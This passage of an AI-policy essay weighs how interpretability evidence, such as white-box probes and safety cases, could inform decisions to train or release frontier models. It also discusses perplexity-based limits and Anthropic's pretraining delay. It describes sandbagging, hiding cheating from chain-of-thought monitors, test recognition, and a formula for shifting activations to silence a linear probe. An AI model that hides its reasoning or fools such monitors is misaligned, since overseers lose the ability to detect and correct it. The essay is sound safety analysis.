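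In its 2025 revisions, Google DeepMind described "early warning evaluations", each with an "alert threshold" meant to trigger before a model could reach a dangerous level between two rounds of testing. These tests are behavioural and depend on the same kind of forecast as Anthropic's sixfold margin. For models that might deceive their developers, Google DeepMind's framework relies first on automated monitoring of the chain of thought. It leaves the harder case, a model that can reason effectively in ways nobody can monitor, to further research.

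OpenAI's April 2025 framework required safeguards before release for models at the "High" capability level, and during development as well for models at the "Critical" level. It listed sandbagging as a subject for research but set no threshold at which safeguards would be required. Neither company's 2025 framework made a release depend on examining a model's activations. For OpenAI, the gap became more serious with GPT-6 Astra, when the company concluded that its monitoring probably couldn't reliably catch covert sandbagging.

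## How an interpretability finding could change a decision

An interpretability finding can affect a decision even if no policy requires anyone to look for it. It has four possible uses, each of which requires much more accurate tools than the one before. Evaluators could run more tests because of it, or use it to decide whether to believe a low score. A developer could make it a premise in a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. A developer could also make a satisfactory result a condition for going ahead.

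### What an alarm or a silence is worth

Suppose a developer checks each new model with a white-box tool that looks for hidden dangerous capabilities. It believes that 5% of models like this one have such a capability. The tool flags 80% of the models that have one and 10% of those that don't. For 1,000 such models, the results would be:

| Result | Models with a hidden capability | Models without one | Probability of a hidden capability |
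|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 40 | 95 | 30% |
| Silence | 10 | 855 | 1.2% |

An alarm makes a hidden capability about six times as likely as before, but most alarms are still false. Silence is reassuring if the detection rate really is 80%. With a prior probability p, a detection rate d and a false-alarm rate f, the risk that remains after silence is

P(hidden | silence) = p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

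Developers have no good way to measure d for natural flaws, and results on planted ones vary with the training recipe. If d is really 30%, the tool misses 35 of the 50 dangerous models, and a model that triggers no alarm still has a 3.9% chance of being dangerous. The developer would think the risk had fallen by three-quarters when it had fallen by about a fifth. An alarm would still raise the probability to 14%, which is enough to justify investigating.

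The prior is also a guess. If 20% of such models had a hidden capability, the chance that a model had one would still be 5.3% after the better tool found nothing, slightly higher than the first developer's prior.

### The accuracy each use needs

The table gives rough requirements for the same invented case, starting from a 5% prior. The 1% and 0.1% limits are illustrative because no scaling policy sets such figures.

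| Use | Accuracy needed | Who could reasonably decide |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger for more tests | More alarms on flawed models than on sound ones | The evaluators |
| Check on a low score | 83% detection, to bring the risk below 1% | The person who applies the scaling policy |
| Premise in a safety case | 98% detection, to bring the risk below 0.1% | Senior executives, after outside review |
| Condition for going ahead | 98% detection and at most 5% false alarms, so that most alarms are correct | A body that doesn't profit from the release |

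A trigger can be useful even if it is sometimes wrong, because another test follows it. If the hypothetical developer's third model, which scored 11 out of 100, had set off an alarm, the evaluators could have trained it on a few correct solutions and tested it again. A score of 40 would have been above the policy's threshold of 30 for hardened security, so the developer could have started the nine-month installation before the fourth model existed. If the score had stayed at 11, the developer would have lost only the resources spent on the second test.

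When evaluators use an interpretability tool to support a low score, they treat its failure to find flaws as evidence that there are none. To show with 95% confidence that the tool detects at least 83% of flaws, they would have to catch 16 out of 16 planted flaws with it, and the planted flaws would have to resemble natural ones. The person who applies the scaling policy should decide whether this evidence is strong enough to accept the score, because the score determines which safeguards the policy requires.

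By the same calculation, the safety case would require the test to catch 174 models out of 174, but AuditBench has only 56. A safety case can, however, combine several kinds of evidence. If a second test had the same error rates as the first and its errors were independent, a model that neither test flagged would have a risk of about 0.26%. If the second test missed exactly the same dangerous models, the risk would stay above 1%. Outside reviewers would therefore need to ask what the two tests have in common, such as the Claude model that grades both.

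A condition for going ahead also has to avoid stopping sound models. At the original error rates, 95 of the 135 models that set off an alarm would be sound, so developers would face strong pressure to overrule the condition.

If a model passes whenever the tool finds nothing, a developer can get more models through by using a worse tool. Out of 1,000 models, 865 pass with a tool that detects 80% of dangerous models, while 890 pass with one that detects 30%, and all 25 of the extra models are dangerous. Someone other than the developer therefore has to approve both the tool and the result.

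### The case for strong use

Amodei argues that behavioural tests are least reliable when evaluators are looking for deceit. He compares them to asking someone whether they are a terrorist, since the answer may be informative but nobody should depend on it. His "brain scans" would be used on models at ASL-4, for example. Researchers would scan a model, treat the problem and scan it again, as a doctor might use an MRI before and after treatment. He thought a lead of one or two years over authoritarian countries could determine whether a working scan is ready in time.

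Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, made a related proposal in *Towards Understanding-Based Safety Evaluations* (2023). He thought behavioural tests were a reasonable way to look for dangerous capabilities but a poor way to show that a model is aligned, because a deceptive model would behave well during the test. He wanted a standard that required developers to show they understand their models but let them choose the method.

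A developer could test its understanding of a model by stating in advance how a particular change in training would affect the model's behaviour, then making the change and publishing the result. Howe's registered forecast of induction heads is a small example. This test avoids rewarding tools that find nothing, because a developer that understands its model poorly would predict badly.

Anthropic explored how such evidence might fit into a formal argument in *Three Sketches of ASL-4 Safety Case Components* (2024). One sketch relied on mechanistic interpretability. Another relied on AI control, which means limiting what a model could do even if it tried to cause harm. The third relied on whether training had given the model any incentive to cause harm. Anthropic offered these hypothetical arguments for discussion and did not commit to using them.

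A simple interpretability argument against sabotage needs at least three premises:

- A model that planned sabotage would represent the plan in its activations.
- The developer's tools would detect that representation.
- The developer has looked at enough realistic inputs to expect the plan to appear if there was one.

If a developer were 95% confident in each of the three premises, and they were independent, it could be only about 86% confident in all of them. The AISI game gives a reason to doubt the first premise, because the red team trained sandbagging directly into its models, which could then sandbag without planning to. Planted flaws can help test the tools, but any realistic sample of inputs could miss a behaviour with a rare trigger. An argument like this is worth making because it shows where it could fail, but it could not yet support a release by itself.

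### Objections and replies

Neel Nanda, the lead author of the grokking study, now heads interpretability research at Google DeepMind. He argued in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025) that neither interpretability nor black-box methods are on course to show with high confidence that a model isn't deceptive. He still considers interpretability valuable as one of several layers of defence.

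Supporters can reply that most of these uses only require interpretability to be one layer of protection among several. A finding that triggers more tests doesn't need to be highly reliable, and a safety case can draw on several imperfect methods if they fail for different reasons. But Nanda's argument is hard to answer when release depends on one tool finding nothing. In the invented example, a developer who mistakes a 30% detection rate for 80% gets almost no protection.

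Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and Laura Hiscott argued in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) that years of work on mechanistic interpretability had produced little practical benefit. They think a large neural network may be too complex to reduce to mechanisms that people can follow, much as one can't explain the weather by tracking individual molecules. They favour a top-down approach that studies patterns across the whole network.

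Many of the white-box tests that developers now run work without explaining how the model produces a behavior. Anthropic suppressed test recognition in Opus 4.6 without tracing any circuit, and OpenAI's activation classifiers don't require a known mechanism either. Hendrycks and Hiscott's objection is therefore a problem mainly for plans that need a nearly complete account of a model, such as the more ambitious versions of Amodei's scan. Evaluators could use a probe as a trigger even if the objection is entirely right.

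In *The Open-Box Fallacy*, Konrad, Adam and colleagues (2026) accept that evidence from a model's internals is useful but argue that it should not decide whether anyone may use the model. They point out that societies license surgeons without a theory of how surgeons think, relying instead on exams, supervised practice, monitoring of outcomes, liability, and the power to withdraw a licence.

They add that a model's ability can vary sharply between similar tasks, so authorities should approve a particular use of a model, not the model in general. In one experiment they cite, AI improved consultants' work on many tasks, but on a complex managerial task beyond its ability, consultants using it were 19 percentage points less likely to reach a correct solution. Konrad and colleagues propose six requirements for each deployment:

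- a defined area of use
- a way to check outputs
- monitoring after release
- a named party who is responsible
- a way for affected people to appeal
- a procedure for withdrawing approval

Each requirement scores 1 if the deployment meets it and 0 if not, and the overall score is the lowest of the six:

V = min(v₁, v₂, …, v₆)

Under this rule, excellent interpretability evidence can't make up for a missing monitoring plan. The rule is sensible for a hospital or a bank, and the paper focuses mostly on health care, credit, employment and criminal justice. It fits less well with a developer's decision to train a model or use it internally. Withdrawing approval doesn't stop someone who has already stolen the weights, and a developer decides whether to train a model before any particular use exists.

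A model may also perform differently because it recognises a test, which surgeons usually don't do. Konrad and colleagues acknowledge that such models can undermine external checks as well as benchmarks, and they recommend using many independent evaluators. This helps if the evaluators' methods differ, but if they all test behaviour, a model that recognises tests could mislead them all.

They cite a clinical study that found a gap of 53 percentage points between detecting hazards in a model's activations and the model's output behaviour. They take this as a sign that evidence about internals doesn't guarantee good behaviour. The gap also supports white-box capability tests, because examining only the outputs would have underestimated the information available inside the model. Such an underestimate could be dangerous when deciding whether a model has reached a capability threshold.

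### Why training against a signal can spoil it

A developer that finds a problem will want to train it away. The easiest method is to add a penalty to the training loss whenever the detector flags the model. But the penalty can fall either because the model behaves better or because the problem becomes harder to detect, and training tends to produce whichever change interferes least with the other objectives.

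A linear probe shows how cheap evasion can be. Subtracting a small multiple of its weights w from the activations h gives

h′ = h − (s/‖w‖²)·w

which lowers the score by exactly s and leaves every direction at right angles to w unchanged. If later layers can get the same information from one of those other directions, the model can deceive as well as before while the probe stays silent. Retraining the probe may restore it, but evaluators won't know that they need to do so unless they have some other evidence of deception.

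Researchers have seen a similar effect in models' written reasoning, which developers also want to monitor. OpenAI researchers reported in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025) that a model penalised for writing about its cheating learned to cheat without writing about it. Activations may be easier or harder to disguise than text, but the incentive to disguise them is the same.

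A developer can spoil a detector without ever putting it in the loss. Suppose it retrains a flawed model each time the alarm sounds, the retraining never fixes the flaw, and the detector independently catches the flaw 80% of the time. The probability that a flawed model passes within five attempts is

1 − 0.8⁵ = 0.67

The developer would release the model that passed and might believe it had fixed the flaw. The number of failed attempts is therefore part of the evidence, so a safety case should report it.

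If a developer protects a detector by keeping it out of training, it gives up what may be its most direct way to correct the flaw and has to find the cause instead. This can work well, as when Anthropic traced Opus 4.6's unexpected changes of language to faulty training examples. Other flaws may have no single cause that anyone can find. The developer could use one set of detectors during training and reserve another for the final test, but it would have to build both, and a model that learned to evade the first set might also evade the second.

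It also has to limit how often the training team sees the results. The corrections Anthropic made after monitoring Mythos Preview's features were probably worthwhile. Because people had to identify the cause each time, the corrections put much less pressure on the model to evade detection than an automatic penalty would. But repeating such corrections many times could still select for problems that the features miss. In Amodei's cycle of scan, treatment and second scan, the second scan is most informative if the researchers never used its result to choose the treatment.

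### A limit based on perplexity

On 22 November 2026, Jakub Pachocki proposed that AI developers agree not to develop models past a set limit until they understood their models better. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, he suggests basing the limit on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, along with other measurements. Sam Altman backed the proposal, according to The Standard's *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric*.

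For a text of N tokens, if the model gives the i-th correct token a probability of qᵢ, then

log-perplexity = −(1/N)·(log q₁ + log q₂ + … + log q_N)

Log-perplexity is the pretraining loss, measured on text held out of training. Perplexity is the exponential of this number. A perfect predictor would have a log-perplexity of 0. Pachocki published OpenAI's scores on its internal codebase, which it uses to track pretraining. The last column converts each score into the geometric mean of the probabilities given to the correct tokens.

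| Model or range | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| Model that began to produce major mathematical results | 0.76 | 47% |
| Range where Pachocki expects further transformative abilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | 50% to 51% |

Pachocki associates small differences in these probabilities with large changes in ability. He acknowledges that nobody could have known in advance which abilities would appear at which score, and that he doesn't know what will appear between 0.68 and 0.70. His limit would stop development before an unknown jump, so nobody would have to forecast which skill will appear. That is an advantage over a test for one dangerous ability, though he expects a jump in this range based on extrapolation from recent models.

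Different companies' scores aren't directly comparable, because they divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a 1,000-byte passage equally well, and the negative logarithms of their probabilities add up to 200 for each. If one model's tokenizer splits the passage into 250 tokens and the other's into 300, then

200/250 = 0.80 and 200/300 = 0.67

The second model would seem to have passed Pachocki's range, even though it predicts the passage no better. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, objects that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, so a simple limit would put Anthropic at a disadvantage. Three OpenAI employees replied that nobody had proposed a specific rule and that adjusting for the difference was easy.

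They are right about the arithmetic. Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's AI chief, suggested measuring bits per byte, as quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. This divides the total by the length of the text, which is the same for everyone:

200 / (1,000 × ln 2) = 0.29 bits per byte

Microsoft also tested its MAI-2 Base on OpenAI's data, and it scored 0.819. That score is directly comparable with OpenAI's because the two companies use the same tokenizer. A shared rule would still need shared test data that no company had trained on, and companies could disagree about which kinds of text matter.

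The measure also omits much of what makes a model capable. Pachocki concedes that chain-of-thought reasoning greatly increases ability without lowering perplexity. Zvi Mowshowitz notes on thezvi that OpenAI's scores barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, so most of its progress came from later training. A limit on pretraining alone would have done almost nothing to restrain that progress.

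Even as a measure of prediction, perplexity can mislead. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) shows mathematically that it doesn't always favour the more accurate model. Suppose two models repeatedly choose between two tokens. The first always gives the correct token a probability of 0.55, so it is always right and has a log-perplexity of 0.60. The second gives the correct token 0.9 nine times out of ten and 0.1 the other time, so it is wrong a tenth of the time, yet its log-perplexity is 0.33, which is lower and therefore better. This problem probably matters less when the models have similar training, but a limit shared across the industry would also have to cover very different models.

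In a comment on Davidmanheim's post, Zach Stein-Perlman adds that a company could deliberately make a model worse at predicting the test data while hardly affecting the abilities it cares about. Davidmanheim agrees this is possible, but thinks most other measures are easier to game. Stein-Perlman also points out that researchers could keep improving their algorithms under the limit and advance quickly once it was lifted. He prefers limits on computing power or mandatory delays before companies deploy new models.

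The condition for lifting the limit is the hardest part of the proposal to complete. Pachocki suggests a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring as a possible milestone but doesn't define how well it should work. He also set no initial limit or date, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*. Stein-Perlman doubts that anyone will soon find strong evidence that it is safe to resume.

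One possible standard is an agreed detection rate on planted flaws, which outsiders would measure on recipes the developer hadn't seen. Another is successful predictions about new models, which would test the kind of understanding Hubinger wanted. Either might not carry over to the next generation of models. But without a standard like these, companies could agree to the limit and still disagree about when to lift it, and the company furthest ahead would have the most to gain from declaring the milestone met.

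Spacing successive limits is also difficult because text contains some randomness that no model can predict, and Pachocki says nobody knows how much. As models approach the perplexity floor set by this randomness, a given fall in perplexity will correspond to a larger gain in intelligence, so limits 0.05 apart would allow larger and larger jumps in intelligence.

### Before training, during training and after it

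A developer can act on an interpretability finding at several points. The evidence generally improves with time, but the longer the developer waits, the fewer harms it can prevent.

| Decision point | Internals available | What a delay can still prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Before pretraining | Those of earlier models | Theft of the new model's weights, and every later harm |
| At a checkpoint | Those of the unfinished model | Further growth in its abilities |
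| Before internal use | Those of the finished model | Sabotage of research or of later models |
| Before release | Those of the finished model, plus records of its internal use | Misuse by customers |

Researchers can't examine a new model before pretraining, so they need evidence that their security and alignment methods would work for a more capable model. A finding from a training checkpoint is about the new model itself, but it may no longer hold when training ends. Researchers can examine the model much more thoroughly just before release, but by then staff may have been using it for months.

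Anthropic chose the earliest of these points in late 2026, when it delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic would "require a higher standard of alignment and security than we had at that time" (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). The company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and better protect its weights. He said that no safety or security incident had prompted the decision.

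The delay shows that a leading developer can postpone training without first finding a dangerous ability in the new model. Amodei explained the decision by referring to a general standard and didn't attribute it to any measurement of a model's internals, so the delay is not yet evidence that interpretability can change such a decision.

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. A six-week delay would use up an eighth to a quarter of the lead over Chinese models. In 2025 he had hoped for a lead of one or two years, part of which could go towards interpretability, so there is less time for that work than he wanted.

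Small-scale research continued during the delay, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). Anthropic also moved dozens of technical staff into safety and related work, and began revising its reinforcement-learning environments and pretraining data. These changes could make the next model safer whether or not anyone can interpret it. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic delays next AI model by at least 6 weeks* reports that the company says it will extend the delay if its progress on safety and security is unsatisfactory in January.

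Anthropic is also trying out a rule that gives interpretability researchers a clearer opportunity. For 14 days after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier, the company may not use that model to help improve the next generation. Mynavi News reports that the wait is meant to give people time to study the new model, and that staff may use it for safety and security research once they have confirmed it is safe to use internally. Two weeks should be enough to run existing probes, but building new tools for a large model and following up on their results could easily take longer. Amodei wants legislation to require a wait of about 60 to 90 days, which regulators could extend.

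His proposed legislation would also require risk assessments before companies train a new frontier model, use it internally or release it. Government agencies or licensed third parties would test the models, and the authorities could block any of these steps if the risk was unacceptable. This goes well beyond his 2025 position. Such a law could require sufficient evidence without naming a method, which partly answers his earlier objection to making scans compulsory.

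Anthropic has also proposed a narrower version. Anthony Cimino, who leads its federal affairs team, said the company wants the US Commerce Department to be able to ask a court to block a model with dangerous capabilities and insufficient safeguards, according to thezvi in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. An independent evaluator's assessment would support the request. An ambiguous alarm from a probe would probably do little to persuade a court unless the evaluator had confirmed it with another test. A confirmed rise in a model's score after further training would be much easier to defend.

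Some critics want stronger limits. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports that Representative Greg Casar told his followers the law should ban AI "too powerful for humans to control". Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe it couldn't build AI safely.

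Mowshowitz replies in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei doesn't explain how Anthropic would discover this. He also doubts that outside evaluators are getting the full employee-like access companies promised, because the companies want to protect their intellectual property. Without access to a model's internals, evaluators couldn't check a white-box finding that a company used to justify going ahead.

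Anthropic could answer part of this criticism before pretraining begins in January by publishing which results would make it extend the delay. For example, it could commit to a longer delay if its auditors failed to find enough of the flaws that an outside team had planted in its current models. This test would not establish anything definite about the new model, but everyone would know beforehand what counted as failure.
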